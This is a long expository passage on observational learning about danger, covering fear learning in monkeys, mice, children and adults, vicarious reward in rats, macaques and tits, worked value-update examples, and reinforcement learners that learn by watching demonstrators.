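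The edited tapes also show how easily an observer can mistake the cause of another animal's fear. The monkeys learned to fear a toy crocodile by watching demonstrators that were actually reacting to a snake. One of those demonstrators had grown up in the laboratory and had learned to fear snakes by watching. A fear can therefore pass from animal to animal without any of them meeting the danger again. One encounter can teach many animals this way, but a mistaken fear would spread just as efficiently.

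The monkeys' fear also lasted longer than the simplest version of the Pavlovian account predicts. Under the update rule of Lind and colleagues, a demonstrator's panic might be worth −1 in the first session, but only −0.5 in the second and −0.25 in the third because it soon stops being upsetting. With a learning rate of 0.5, the value of the snake would fall from 0 to −0.5, stay there, and then rise to −0.375, so the fear would begin to fade while the demonstrations were still going on. In the experiments, the fear was already at full strength when the researchers first tested for it, after the fourth session, and had not changed significantly by the twelfth. Either a demonstrator's panic keeps its effect when a snake is present, or a learned fear fades much more slowly than it forms. An engineer who used the simple rule would need to add a similar effect, or the agent would gradually unlearn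 its warnings.

### When the demonstrator is calm

Observers also learn from calm demonstrators. *How observing others influences the subsequent acquisition of fear of bodily sensations* (Albert, Benke and Melzig, 2026) describes a 1986 experiment in which Mineka and Cook first let rhesus monkeys watch another monkey that was unafraid of snakes. When these observers later watched a frightened monkey with a snake, they learned less fear than other monkeys did, or none at all. Psychologists call this immunization. Monkeys whose first demonstrator was frightened learned fear more readily from the next one.

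*Inhibition of Vicariously Learned Fear in Children Using Positive Modeling* (Askew, Reynolds and colleagues, 2015) reports a similar finding in children aged 7 to 10. The children saw pictures of unfamiliar Australian marsupials, such as the quoll and the cuscus, paired with photographs of frightened faces. They then answered questions about how threatening each animal was and placed a Lego figure on a model nature reserve, and the researchers measured the figure's distance from the animal. Children who had first seen positive reactions to an animal learned less fear of it, as did children who had first seen only the animal.

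Written information did not have this effect. In a separate experiment, 56 children read either a leaflet explaining that people can be afraid of harmless things just because they saw somebody else afraid, or one with neutral facts about the animals. Neither leaflet reduced what the children then learned from the frightened faces. This supports treating instruction and observation separately, although a leaflet is a weaker form of instruction than a parent's warning.

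Immunization is useful when the cue is harmless, but a calm demonstrator does harm when the cue is dangerous. A monkey that has watched a companion sit calmly beside a venomous snake may ignore the next monkey's terror, even though the first companion was only lucky. As the 299 ledge crossings showed, an observer that lets a few calm demonstrations cancel a later alarm gives them far too much weight.

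The effect of first-hand experience seems harder to cancel. Albert and colleagues randomly assigned 74 people to watch a film of a man reacting fearfully to brief breathlessness, a film of the same man reacting calmly, or a film of an empty chair. In the first two films, one of two coloured shapes came before the breathlessness. All the participants then went through the procedure themselves, with a device that made breathing difficult. Those who had watched either film of the man already knew which shape signalled breathlessness. After experiencing it themselves, all three groups learned to fear that shape, so watching a calm demonstrator did not prevent first-hand learning. Only those who had watched the fearful man startled more at the dangerous shape than at the safe one while they were learning. Albert and colleagues treat that result as preliminary because they had not predicted it.

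### Mice behind a clear wall

Work on mice shows which parts of the brain are involved. *Roles of mediodorsal thalamus in observational fear-related neural activity* (Ramesh, Nair and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical procedure. A transparent wall divides a box into two chambers. One mouse, the demonstrator, stands on a metal grid, and another, the observer, stands on a solid floor that protects it from shocks. After five quiet minutes, the demonstrator receives 20 two-second shocks, 30 to 60 seconds apart. The observer has never been shocked, but it freezes, which is a normal response to danger in mice. In earlier experiments, observers froze much less when the wall was opaque.

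The signal appears to travel through the anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain, to the amygdala, which is central to learning fear. Some cingulate cells become active when the observer sees another mouse get a shock. *Systems consolidation induces multiple memory engrams for a flexible recall strategy* (Terranova, Yokose and colleagues, 2023) describes these cells as delivering the unconditioned stimulus to the amygdala, where the observer's surroundings become associated with it. This description links each step of the Pavlovian account to a brain region.

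Inactivation experiments mostly support this picture. Blocking the path from the cingulate to the amygdala during the shocks reduced the observers' freezing, as did disabling the mediodorsal thalamus, a deeper region that sends signals to the cingulate. Ramesh and colleagues tried to connect the two findings by recording 391 cingulate cells in three mice. Of these, 27 (6.9 per cent) responded to the demonstrator's shocks, compared with 61.7 per cent in an earlier study of rats. When they used light to silence the input from the thalamus, 26 of the 27 stopped responding, but the mice froze about as much as before. They suspect that the light reached too little of the cingulate, or that other inputs compensated. With three mice, they could also have missed a moderate drop in freezing. Until somebody repeats the experiment on more animals, it is unclear how much those cells contribute to the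 fear.

Freezing is also an incomplete measure of an animal's response to a hazard, because it doesn't move the animal away. In *Ventromedial prefrontal neurons represent self-states shaped by vicarious fear in male mice*, Huang, Chung and colleagues (2023) used software to track observers' movements while the demonstrator received 60 shocks in ten minutes. The observers froze and also retreated to the far side of their chamber. In 17 mice, the researchers silenced the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a neighbouring region at the front of the brain. These mice froze as much as the 15 controls but stayed closer to the demonstrator. Retreating from danger therefore depends partly on different brain mechanisms from freezing, so measuring only freezing doesn't show whether the observer would keep away.

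Huang, Ramesh and their colleagues measured what observers did during the shocks. Their results show that fear spreads from one mouse to another, but not that the observers learned anything.

### Learning to fear the wrong place

Terranova and colleagues tested for a lasting change by putting observers back in the apparatus 1 day or 28 days after the shocks. After one day, a mouse froze in the chamber it had watched from but not in the demonstrator's chamber, where the shocks had happened. When it could move freely between the two, it was not especially reluctant to enter the demonstrator's chamber. After 28 days, it froze in both chambers and spent less time in the demonstrator's chamber than mice that had seen no shocks. Its fear had apparently not spread to everything, since it did not freeze noticeably in an unfamiliar box or in a copy of the demonstrator's chamber with a cover over the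 grid.

So for at least a day, the mouse fears the place where it was safe and will walk onto the grid that hurt its companion. The Pavlovian account can explain this mistake, because the fear attaches to whatever the observer perceives while it is upset, including its own chamber. The view through the wall was part of the cue, since observers did not freeze when an opaque partition blocked it. The monkeys had less of a problem, because a snake looks much the same from nearby as it does to the animal watching. A ledge or a grid floor looks quite different from a distance, which makes the correspondence problem harder.

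If wild mice take this long, many could meet the hazard before the lesson could help them. Terranova and colleagues tested only two time points, and nobody has shown what happens during the four weeks, so the change may come much earlier than day 28.

### Does the observer need pain of its own?

Some laboratories give the observer a few shocks before it watches, a variant that researchers call experience-dependent. Rats and mice that have been shocked tend to freeze more at another animal's distress than those that haven't. This could weaken the claim that observers need no first-hand experience.

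One explanation is that the earlier shocks teach the observer what distress means. A rat that squeals when shocked hears its own squeal while feeling pain, so another rat's squeal may later remind it of pain. Another explanation is that the shocks make the animal more nervous in general, or afraid of boxes with grid floors, so it would freeze more at almost anything. Giving some animals a different kind of unpleasant experience, in a different place, would help distinguish the two explanations. If only shocks increased the response, the first would be more likely.

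The laboratory monkeys that had never met a snake learned to fear snakes from other monkeys, so an animal can learn to fear a hazard without first-hand experience of it. But every monkey, mouse and person in these experiments had felt some kind of pain before, if only from a fall or a bite, and nobody could run the experiment on an animal that hadn't. The evidence that observation can replace first-hand experience of a particular hazard therefore comes entirely from observers that already knew what it was like to be hurt.

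This qualification matters little for animals, since small injuries are common and survivable. An artificial agent starts with no pain, so its designers would have to build in a negative reaction to other agents' misfortunes or let the agent learn one from mild penalties it receives itself.

Some experiments on people are misleading on this point because participants learn about the hazard from their own experience, and others teach them only how to avoid it. Cameron, Schlund and Dymond (2015), in *Generalization of socially transmitted and instructed avoidance*, compared two ways of teaching 54 adults to avoid a shock. All of the adults first received six shocks, each after the same circle. One group then received instructions to click on a circle when a black border appeared on the screen, while the other watched a four-minute film of a man doing this. Both groups then avoided the shock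 to a similar degree.

### People watching people

There is better evidence that people can learn about a danger itself by watching. Cameron and colleagues summarise an experiment by Olsson and Phelps in which one group received shocks after seeing a picture of an angry face, a second group watched somebody else receive them, and a third group was told about them. When they later saw the face, all three groups sweated about equally, and sweating is a standard measure of arousal.

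Knobloch, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving temporal threat uncertainty by observational learning*, asked whether observers also learn when a danger will strike. Their participants watched films of a man with a cuff on his arm, supposedly a patient trying a new and painful way to measure blood pressure, though he was actually reacting to heat. On a screen in front of him, a slider moved along one of three bars, each with a coloured section. On one bar, the pain came as the slider crossed the coloured section. On another, it could come at any point, and on the third it never came. The participants were not told how the bars related to the pain. Later they saw the same bars and rated how strongly they expected pain.

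Both groups of participants, 20 in the first experiment and 23 in the second, learned to expect the man's pain at the coloured section of the first bar and as soon as the slider started to move on the second. None of them received any painful stimulation. Brain scans of the second group showed stronger responses to the man's pain in the amygdala, insula and hippocampus when the pain was predictable. Because the participants had nothing to run away from, these experiments show that they knew what to expect, but not whether they would have acted on it.

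It is less clear how much the demonstrator's identity matters. Skversky-Blocq and colleagues review three studies that compared a child's own parent with an unfamiliar adult. In two of them, children aged 6 to 12 learned equally well from both. In the third, participants aged 6 to 17 learned more from their own parent. Including teenagers probably doesn't fully explain the third result, since parents would be expected to matter more to younger children. A stranger's fear therefore seems to be enough for children to learn from, though a parent's may add something.

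Adults learn more from a demonstrator of their own racial group, and in one experiment they also learned more from somebody who supported the same sports team. Neither trait makes a demonstrator a better guide to danger, so designers of artificial observers have a reason not to copy how people weight demonstrators. Designers also have little human evidence for setting a trust coefficient, a number that scales what the observer learns from each demonstrator, because the review found no experiment on vicarious fear that directly varied how trustworthy or skilled the demonstrator was.

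The demonstrator's state of mind has a more predictable effect. In one study in the review, people learned to tell a dangerous cue from a safe one equally well whether the demonstrator was anxious or relaxed. But those who watched the anxious demonstrator took longer to lose their fear once the cue no longer predicted danger (a loss psychologists call extinction). An anxious demonstrator can therefore keep an observer cautious for longer without teaching it more about the danger.

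### Special mechanism or ordinary learning

Researchers disagree about whether evolution has given animals a special mechanism for learning from others. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes has long argued that animals learn from others by the same associative processes they use for everything else. In her view, evolution may have shaped what animals notice about each other without giving them separate rules for learning from it. If she is right, engineers could simply give an artificial observer an ordinary value update.

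Askew and colleagues designed their experiments with children partly to test whether learning by observation works like direct conditioning. In direct conditioning, an animal that has often met a cue without any consequence is slower to learn that the cue signals danger. In the same way, frightened faces had less effect on children who had seen the marsupial before it was paired with those faces. Terranova and colleagues found similar evidence in mice. A mouse's memory of its own shocks depends on the hippocampus at first and on the prefrontal cortex some weeks later, and memories of another mouse's shocks showed the same shift.

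The contrast between snakes and flowers also appears in first-hand learning, so it isn't evidence of a special mechanism for social learning. Cook and Mineka cite experiments in which people received shocks after seeing pictures of snakes or flowers, and their responses to the snakes usually faded more slowly. *Fears, Phobias, and Preparedness* (Ohman and Mineka, 2001) explains the contrast by an evolved fear module, centred on the amygdala, that responds most readily to dangers from the evolutionary past. Such a module would affect both kinds of learning.

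Empathy might be a special mechanism for learning from another's fear, but the evidence is mixed. If observers learn by sharing the demonstrator's feelings, people who share them more should learn more. Skversky-Blocq and colleagues report one experiment in which instructions to empathise with the demonstrator made people more aroused when they later met the cue themselves. A later study that repeated the procedure did not find the effect. The reviewers think it may be enough for an observer to recognise how strongly the demonstrator is reacting, which a machine could do without feeling anything.

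The fear that mice showed of the demonstrator's chamber after 28 days is harder to explain by simple association. Terranova and colleagues suggest that these mice have some understanding that what happened to the demonstrator could happen to them. A simpler possibility is that the grid also became a cue, because the mice could see it through the wall while they watched. They may then have needed time to recognise it from the inside. Both explanations fit the finding that mice did not freeze when a cover hid the grid.

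Overall, the evidence favours Heyes's view of how observers learn and remember, but it does not settle why another animal's fear is upsetting. Monkeys showed distress in their first session, which suggests an inborn reaction, but they had lived among other monkeys and could already have learned that a companion's panic signals danger. Rats and mice that had been shocked before responded more strongly, which suggests that learning plays some part. A clear answer would require testing whether a companion's distress frightens animals that have never had the chance to connect it with harm to themselves.

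## Learning from the outcomes of others' choices

An observer can learn from another animal's fear that a snake or a place is dangerous, but not which action leads to harm. An observer choosing between two paths needs to see which one a demonstrator took and how it turned out. Psychologists call it vicarious reinforcement when seeing an action rewarded makes the observer more likely to perform it, and vicarious punishment when seeing an action punished makes the observer less likely to. These are the instrumental counterparts of the Pavlovian learning in the monkeys and mice.

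### Children and an inflatable doll

The psychologist Albert Bandura published the best-known experiment on this in 1965. Children watched an adult attack an inflatable doll. Some then saw a second adult praise the attacker and hand over sweets and soft drinks, according to Texas Wesleyan University's *The Bobo Doll Studies & Media Violence*. Others saw the second adult call the attacker a bully and deliver a spanking with a rolled-up magazine. A third group saw no consequences. When the children later had the doll to themselves, those who had seen the punishment attacked it less than the other two groups did.

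Bandura then offered all the children a reward for every act they could reproduce. According to *Albert Bandura*, a teaching page from the University of Texas at El Paso, the reward was stickers and juice, and the three groups now performed equally well. The children who had seen the punishment had learned the attacks as well as the others but had held back from copying them. A theory from 1941 held that children learn to copy an act only if they perform it and are rewarded, but these children had learned the acts before performing any of them.

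An observer can learn from a demonstration both how to perform an act and what results from it, and the experiment separates the two. The stickers changed what the children expected to result from hitting the doll, so they hit it. Similarly, an observer that knows how to reach a ledge and how likely it is to fall may still go there if the reward is large enough, even though the reward doesn't make the ledge safer.

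What the children learned about consequences is less clear. The psychologists Walters and Parke ran a related experiment with films about breaking a prohibition, and suggested that what happens to a demonstrator may only signal what is permitted. That would make the doll experiment a poor guide to physical hazards, since approval doesn't make a ledge any safer to walk on. They also found that children who had seen the demonstrator punished broke the prohibition more readily than children who had seen no film. If the same is true of hazards, showing an accident could suggest a dangerous act to observers who would not otherwise have thought of it.

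Bandura (1971), in *Social Learning Theory*, divided learning from a demonstrator into four processes. Attention comes first, because people learn little from a demonstrator they don't watch closely. They mostly watch the people they spend time with. Retention means storing what they saw, as images or in words. Someone who has watched another person walk a route can recall it more accurately as a string of left and right turns than as a series of pictures. Reproduction means turning the memory into movement, which can fail even when the memory is good. In Bandura's example, a child may have learned how to drive a car but be too short to operate the controls. Motivation determines whether people do what they have learned, and the punished and rewarded groups differed in motivation.

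These processes describe how someone learns a behaviour, which is different from acquiring a fear. An observer has to notice and remember a fall to learn from it, but doesn't need to be able to reproduce it. Bandura separately discusses how people can develop emotional reactions by watching others in pain or pleasure. For dangerous skills such as swimming and driving, he advises showing learners a competent demonstrator, because the world is "loaded with potentially lethal consequences" for those who make mistakes.

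### Two kinds of prediction error

Bandura's account is not quantitative, so it cannot predict how much a single observation will change an observer's choices. Burke, Tobler and colleagues (2010), in *Neural mechanisms of observational learning*, supplied two update rules that can. They scanned the brains of 21 people who repeatedly chose between two abstract pictures. One picture gave a good result 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. In half the sessions a good result meant gaining 10 points, worth about 33 pence, and in the other half it meant avoiding a loss of 10 points. Before each choice, another player appeared to choose between the same two pictures. Participants had met this player in the waiting room, but a computer made the player's choices. Participants saw the player's choice and its result for some pairs of pictures, only the choice for others, and neither for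 the rest.

When the result is visible, the first rule applies:

Q(a) ← Q(a) + α_S[r_S − Q(a)]

Q(a) is the value the participant gives to picture a, r_S is the reward the other player received for choosing it, and α_S is the learning rate for observed results. This is the ordinary value update, but it uses the other player's reward. The participant then makes their own choice and updates the value again, using their own reward and a separate learning rate.

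When only the choice is visible, there is no reward to put into the rule, so Burke and colleagues use a different error:

P(a) ← P(a) + κ[1 − P(a)]

P(a) is the probability that the participant would choose a, and it also serves as a prediction of what the other player will choose. The term in brackets is large when the other player's choice is unexpected. The imitation factor κ sets how strongly the participant follows that choice.

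Suppose a session with losses has just begun. Both pictures have a value of 0, and the participant is equally likely to choose either. The other player chooses picture A and loses 10 points. If the participant sees the loss, the error is −10 − 0 = −10, and an illustrative learning rate of 0.3 lowers the value of A to −3. A standard formula called softmax turns the two values into a probability:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[Q(A) − Q(B)]))

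Here β sets how strictly the choice follows the values. If the participant sees the loss and β is 0.3, the probability of choosing A falls from 0.5 to 0.29. If the result is hidden, the error is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, and an imitation factor of 0.4 raises the probability of choosing A to 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.7. The error in this second rule is never negative, so an observer that sees only choices can't use the rule to learn to avoid anything a demonstrator does.

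If the participant tries A anyway and also loses 10 points, their own error is −10 − (−3) = −7. With a learning rate of 0.5 for their own results, the value of A falls to −6.5. If they had not watched, the same loss would have lowered it only to −5.

People chose the better picture most often when they saw both the other player's choice and its result, less often when they saw only the choice, and least often when they saw neither. They copied the other player on 66.4 per cent of trials when the results were hidden and on 41.1 per cent when they were shown. When Burke and colleagues analysed the sessions with losses separately, seeing choices alone seemed to help about as much as seeing choices with results. But a direct test found no significant difference between these sessions and the others, so this is weak evidence that copying is especially useful for avoiding harm.

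The participants also made their own choice on every trial, so the experiment shows that adding observation to direct sampling helps, but not that observation can replace direct sampling. In the harder test by Nicolle and colleagues, where people learned about some symbols only by watching, observation was less effective than direct sampling.

The scans linked the two errors to different parts of the brain. Activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, near the side of the front of the brain, rose with the unexpectedness of the other player's choice. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the region that affected how far the observing mice retreated, tracked the error in the other player's result. This second finding is less secure because the researchers searched only an area they had picked in advance, based on earlier work. The ventral striatum, a deeper region that responds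 when people's own rewards exceed their expectations, became more active when the other player did worse than expected. Burke and colleagues could not tell whether this activity helped the participants learn or reflected their enjoyment of seeing somebody else lose.

### When another's reward counts as one's own

Under the first rule, the observer treats another player's result as information about a picture. Alternatively, the observer may find the result rewarding in itself. *Vicarious reward unblocks associative learning about novel cues in male rats* describes a way to test for this using blocking. In blocking, an animal learns little about a sound that accompanies a light if the light already predicts a food pellet perfectly. In most models of conditioning, the error is the reward minus the summed value of all the cues present. If the pellet is worth 1, the error is 1 − (1 + 0) = 0,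 so the sound gains no value. But if the sound also comes with a pellet for a neighbouring rat, and that pellet is worth 0.2 to the observer, for example, the error becomes 1.2 − 1 = 0.2 and the sound should gain some value.

In the main experiment, 20 rats first learned which of two cues predicted a pellet. Over the next four days, the researchers played that cue together with one of two new ones. One new cue signaled that a partner in the next compartment would also get a pellet, and the other signaled that it would not. The researchers then played each cue alone, without food. The rats spent more time at the food trough during the cue that had signaled their partner's pellet. This difference remained when the researchers controlled for the sound of the pellet dispenser, but it disappeared when an opaque wall separated the rats or when the extra pellets fell into an empty compartment. The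 sight or sound of a partner being fed therefore seems to have been necessary.

The difference also disappeared when the partner received a pellet and the observer got nothing. Monkeys' responses to another's reward also depend on what they receive themselves. In *Vicarious reinforcement in rhesus macaques (Macaca mulatta)*, Chang, Winecoff and Platt (2011) taught two male macaques that different symbols meant juice for themselves, for another monkey, for both or for neither. On some trials the macaque had to look at a target before either monkey received juice. When it would get none itself, it failed to look on 71.0 per cent of trials if the other monkey would get some and on 84.8 per cent if neither would. It also preferred giving juice to the other monkey over giving it to neither, but when it was going to get juice anyway, it preferred to be the only one. These preferences vanished when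 the researchers replaced the other monkey with an empty chair and a bottle that collected the juice. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that two animals are too few to generalise from.

Another monkey drinking juice was therefore attractive in one situation and unattractive in the other. Another's misfortune could be attractive too. Suppose two robots compete for one charger, and one falls from a ledge on the way there. The survivor benefits from losing its rival. If its designers added that benefit to the value it assigns to the ledge, it would learn to favor the place where its rival fell. An observer has to separate how an outcome affects its own interests from what the outcome reveals about the place. The experiments with rats and macaques don't show whether animals do this for hazards, because the outcomes in both were food or juice.

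### Birds that watch others eat bitter food

Penguins can learn about a hazard from the result of another penguin's choice. Burke and colleagues describe how Adélie penguins gather at the water's edge before feeding because a leopard seal may be waiting below the surface. Eventually one becomes so hungry that it jumps. One safe jump is weak evidence that the water is safe, but the others also need to eat, so they follow if no seal appears.

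Bitter food is easier to study, since a bird can taste it and survive. In *Social learning within and across predator species reduces attacks on novel aposematic prey*, Hämäläinen, Mappes and colleagues (2020) tested wild-caught blue tits and great tits. (Aposematic prey signal that they are unpleasant to eat, usually with conspicuous colours.) The prey were pieces of almond in small paper packets. Packets marked with a cross blended into the background and tasted normal, while packets marked with a square stood out and tasted bitter. A control group saw only the packets. Birds in the other groups first watched a video of a blue tit or a great tit opening a packet marked with a square, then wiping its beak and shaking its head for 80 seconds. Each group had 12 birds of each species, and the control group had two more blue tits that completed only the first trial.

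The video did not affect which packet a bird attacked first, but it reduced the number of bitter packets that both species ate in the first trial, in which each bird ate 16 items. Based on the fitted model's coefficients, an adult bird would eat about 8.6 bitter packets in the control group, about 6.8 after watching its own species, and about 7.3 after watching the other species.

Over all four trials, the effect was clear in blue tits, which also learned more from watching their own species. In the fitted model, watching another blue tit reduced the odds of eating a bitter packet about as much as one and a half trials of first-hand tasting. This is impressive for one short video, particularly as blue tits initially preferred squares. In great tits the effect was in the same direction but was not statistically significant. The control video contained no bird, so, as Hämäläinen and colleagues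 note, the observers might have chosen a different symbol just to avoid competing with the bird on the screen. Earlier work suggests that the disgust matters, since domestic chicks showed stronger biases in their choices when demonstrators wiped their beaks and shook their heads more.

In *Social transmission in the wild can reduce predation pressure on novel prey signals*, Hämäläinen, Hoppitt and colleagues (2021) studied wild birds, which have more to attend to than captive birds watching a screen. In a Cambridgeshire wood, 79 blue tits and 112 great tits wore electronic tags that recorded each visit to a feeder. Three feeding stations each offered almonds in two colours, one that tasted pleasant and one that didn't. The researchers ran the experiment with three pairs of colours, and each time, within eight days, the birds were making fewer than 10 per cent of their visits to the unpleasant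 colour.

Nobody could record what each bird saw, so the researchers estimated it from the company the birds kept:

O(i) = Σ N(j) × a(i,j)

O(i) is the number of unpleasant meals that bird i is expected to have seen. N(j) is the number of times bird j had visited the unpleasant feeder so far, and a(i,j) estimates how likely the two birds were to be in the same group, based on their visits to feeders with plain almonds. If a bird has a close companion (a = 0.3) that made ten visits to the unpleasant feeder and a distant one (a = 0.1) that made four, it is expected to have seen 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 4 = 3.4 unpleasant meals.

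With all three pairs of colours, birds that had probably seen more unpleasant meals were less likely to choose the unpleasant almonds, after allowing for what they had tasted themselves. The estimates of what each bird had seen predicted choices better than a model in which every bird was equally likely to see every other. This counts against the explanation that the whole population was learning at the same time, though the conclusion is still inferred from which birds fed together. The number of pleasant meals a bird had probably seen had a weaker and less consistent effect. Since the harm was a bad taste, neither study shows how birds would respond to seeing a companion die. Birds in both studies still tasted the food for themselves, but did so less after observing others.

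### Whose choices are worth watching

Wild tits responded more to unpleasant meals eaten by adults than to those eaten by juveniles, most clearly with the yellow and orange almonds. Yet the colours were new to every bird, so an adult's reaction was no better a guide than a juvenile's. People make a related mistake. Ida Selbing, a psychologist at the Karolinska Institutet in Stockholm, studied how a demonstrator's skill affects learning to avoid electric shocks. Her work partly fills a gap in research on vicarious fear, where reviewers had found no experiment that varied skill.

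In one experiment in *Learning From the Behaviors and Experiences of Others* (Selbing, 2017), people chose repeatedly between two options, one of which was more likely to give them a shock. They also watched a demonstrator who was either good or bad at the same task. Participants copied only the good demonstrator's choices, but they learned from the consequences of both demonstrators' choices. This is sensible because a shock is equally informative whoever receives it, even when the的 demonstrator's choice is weak evidence of which option is better.

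In *Beliefs about Others' Abilities Alter Learning from Observation*, Selbing and Olsson (2017) told one group that their demonstrators had high ability and another group that theirs had low ability. People learned less from demonstrators described as low-ability, whatever their real ability, and Selbing thinks this was probably because they paid less attention to them. A designer would build the same error into an artificial agent by applying one low trust coefficient to everything it learns from an unskilled demonstrator. Separate coefficients for the demonstrator's choices and their outcomes would be better, with the outcome coefficient depending on how accurately the outcomes are reported and how similar the demonstrator is to the observer.

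Unskilled demonstrators may be more useful than skilled ones for learning about hazards. Selbing points out that a person's choices show which option they consider best but hardly distinguish the worst from the second worst. For example, if five options are worth −50, −25, 0, 25 and 50 to a demonstrator who chooses by the softmax formula with β at 0.1, the demonstrator will choose the best option about 92 per cent of the time, the second worst about once in 2,000 choices and the worst about once in 24,000. An observer who watches a hundred choices will probably see neither of the two worst options chosen. An unskilled demonstrator would soon show the observer both, and would take the losses itself.

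### Avoidance without a hazard

In many of these experiments, observers chose between the same options they had learned about. In ordinary life, people often see something bad happen near a cue and only later have to decide how to respond to the cue. Mueller, Cohen and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Observational threat learning influences costly avoidance behaviour in healthy humans*, using short films of a man in headphones looking at a monitor. The danger signals were pictures of yellow and blue doorbells. The films influenced participants' later avoidance even though avoiding had a disadvantage, which shows that fear learned by watching can affect what people do as well as what they expect.

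A simple way to model this is to multiply the cue's value, learned by watching, by a weight and add the result to the action's value, learned by doing. With a weight of 0.5, a cue worth −10 takes 5 points off every action that involves it. An action that earns 3 points would then look worse than doing nothing, and the observer would avoid it even after learning its true value, until the fear of the cue faded.

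Groups can also come to avoid something that has never harmed anyone. Suppose two paths are harmless, but every agent believes either might be deadly and values each at −5. The first agent happens to go left and arrives unharmed. Its result of 0 is 5 better than expected, so with a learning rate of 0.5 the value of the left path rises to −2.5, while the right path stays at −5. As the agent keeps surviving, the value of the left path approaches 0. With β at 0.3, it will eventually take the left path 82 per cent of the time. A newcomer that sees it go left becomes more likely to go left too, finds the path safer than expected and becomes an example for others.

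The result is an arbitrary avoidance tradition, a shared habit of staying away from something for no good reason. Unlike the hot stove effect, it can start without anyone having an unlucky experience, because the threat and the first agent's random choice are enough. Seeing outcomes does not help newcomers, because they see only safe arrivals from the left, which seem to confirm that going left is correct.

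The tradition lasts longer the more strictly the agents follow their estimates. At a β of 0.3, they still take the right-hand path about one time in five and will soon discover that it is harmless. At a β of 1, they take it less than one time in a hundred. Such strictness is reasonable if they think the path may be deadly, so traditions about the most serious dangers are the hardest to correct.

One agent seen taking the right path could correct the mistake for many others. An experiment in Selbing's thesis suggests that this can work well in people. Participants first learned to fear a cue through their own experience. Some then met the cue repeatedly without harm, while others watched a calm person do so. Those who had watched were less afraid afterwards, and the researchers traced the difference to seeing that the other person was safe.

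## Reinforcement learners that watch a companion

A bird that sees another bird wipe its beak in disgust eats less of the same food. An ordinary reinforcement learner has no built-in mechanism for reacting this way. It treats another agent as just a moving object in its view, and when that agent is wrecked by a fall, the learner's own reward stays at zero. The learner can still benefit from watching, because the other agent's movements carry information about the world. For more than twenty years, researchers have looked for ways to use that information without giving the learner any sense of how good or bad an outcome was for the other agent.

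### Facts from a visible path

Price and Boutilier (2003), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through Implicit Imitation*, designed an observer that sees which states a demonstrator passes through, but not its actions or rewards. The observer counts how often the demonstrator moves from each state to each other state. It then uses these counts, alongside its own experience, to work out what a state s is worth:

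V(s) = R(s) + γ max{ maxₐ Σ P(t|s,a) V(t), Σ P_D(t|s) V(t) }

R(s) is the observer's own reward in state s, and t is each state that might come next. The first sum is the future reward the observer expects from taking action a, based on its own experience. The second is the future reward it expects from doing whatever the demonstrator did in that state. The observer keeps the larger sum. The demonstrator can have quite different goals, since every reward in the equation is the observer's.

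In a 25-by-25 maze where the best route took 133 steps, a lone learner needed about 200,000 steps of practice to reach the goal reliably, while an observer needed about 20,000.

The method is less helpful with hazards. The observer has to know its reward function in advance, so that it can tell how bad a state is without going there. The designer has therefore already told it what is harmful, and it only has to learn what leads there. The equation also makes much more of safe demonstrations than of fatal ones. Suppose the ground below a ledge is worth −1 and the path beside it 0. An observer that has tried nothing yet thinks that either of its two moves from the ledge is equally likely to end on the path or on the ground, so it values the ledge at about −0.5. If a demonstrator steps back onto the path, the second sum is 0 and the value of the ledge rises to 0. If the demonstrator falls, the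 second sum is about −1, so the observer keeps its −0.5 and the fall changes nothing. (The full program also checks how much evidence supports each estimate, which can sometimes reverse the choice.)

The observer doesn't see the demonstrator's actions, so it has to find out which of its own moves produce the same path. One of the test mazes had a shortcut lined with squares that sent an agent back to the start. Both the observer and a lone learner first settled on a long, safe route. The observer, which had seen a demonstrator use the shortcut, later mastered it and almost doubled the rate at which it reached the goal. It could learn by making mistakes because a wrong move only delayed it.

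A demonstrator with different abilities can do harm. In another test, a river three steps wide lay in front of the goal, with a penalty of 0.2 for each step in the water. The demonstrator crossed by moving east, which the observers could not do directly, and trying to copy it led them into the river. One observer eventually classified the crossing as a move it could not copy and stayed away from the river, so it never reached the goal. Price and Boutilier had programmed another to search at random for a way around any move it couldn't copy, and it found one and soon learned the best route. This worked only because the river was survivable. A learner with no demonstrator found the goal only once in ten runs.

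### A companion worth following

In *Observational Learning by Reinforcement Learning*, Borsa, Munos and colleagues (2017) asked whether a neural network would learn to use a demonstrator without being designed to. The learner shared a set of rooms with a demonstrator that knew which corner held the goal. The learner earned a reward only for reaching the goal, and nothing in its design marked the demonstrator as another agent. When the learner could see the whole layout and the goal, the demonstrator made no difference. When the goal was hidden, the learner reached it in fewer steps with the demonstrator than without, whether or not the network had a memory of earlier steps.

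In a harder version, the learner saw only its immediate surroundings. It learned to look for the demonstrator, get as close as possible and follow it to the goal. It did the same in a nine-room layout that it had never seen. But when Borsa and colleagues took the demonstrator away, the learner didn't try to leave its starting room unless it could see a goal, although it had crossed the same rooms many times. They solved this by gradually hiding the demonstrator during training, from a quarter of the time to all of it, until the learner could reach the goal alone.

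A learner can discover that following a companion is useful only if doing so sometimes leads it to a reward. *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ndousse, Eck and colleagues, 2021) explains why. If a novice watches a skilled agent open a door with a key but earns no reward itself in that episode, it learns nothing. Like the robot that fell from the ledge without a penalty, it has no reward or penalty to learn from.

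To remedy this, they also trained the network to predict what it would see next. To do this well, it has to anticipate what the other agents will do, so a demonstration changes the network even if the learner earns no reward from it.

Ndousse and colleagues tested this in Goal Cycle, a grid with three identical-looking goals that agents must visit in a hidden order. An agent gets a reward of 1 for the first goal it reaches and for each later goal in the right order, and a penalty of 1.5 for a wrong one. Picking at random between the other two goals averages 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1.5 = −0.25 per visit, so a beginner does best to stop after the first. Every learner that trained alone did this, as did every plain PPO learner that trained beside experts. Most of the learners with the prediction task eventually outscored the experts. They waited while an expert tried the goals and received the penalties,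 then followed it once it had found the right order.

This is the closest these older experiments come to learning about a hazard from what it does to somebody else. When the researchers removed the penalty, the learners stopped relying on experts. However, the learners had help that a robot on a ledge would probably lack. Each agent gradually turned from red to blue as it earned rewards and went back to red after a penalty, so its color showed the others how well it was doing. Ndousse and colleagues left the question of how learners could judge others without such a signal to later work. The experts had also learned the game by incurring penalties themselves. The researchers started them on small penalties and raised these gradually, which is impossible with a fatal fall.

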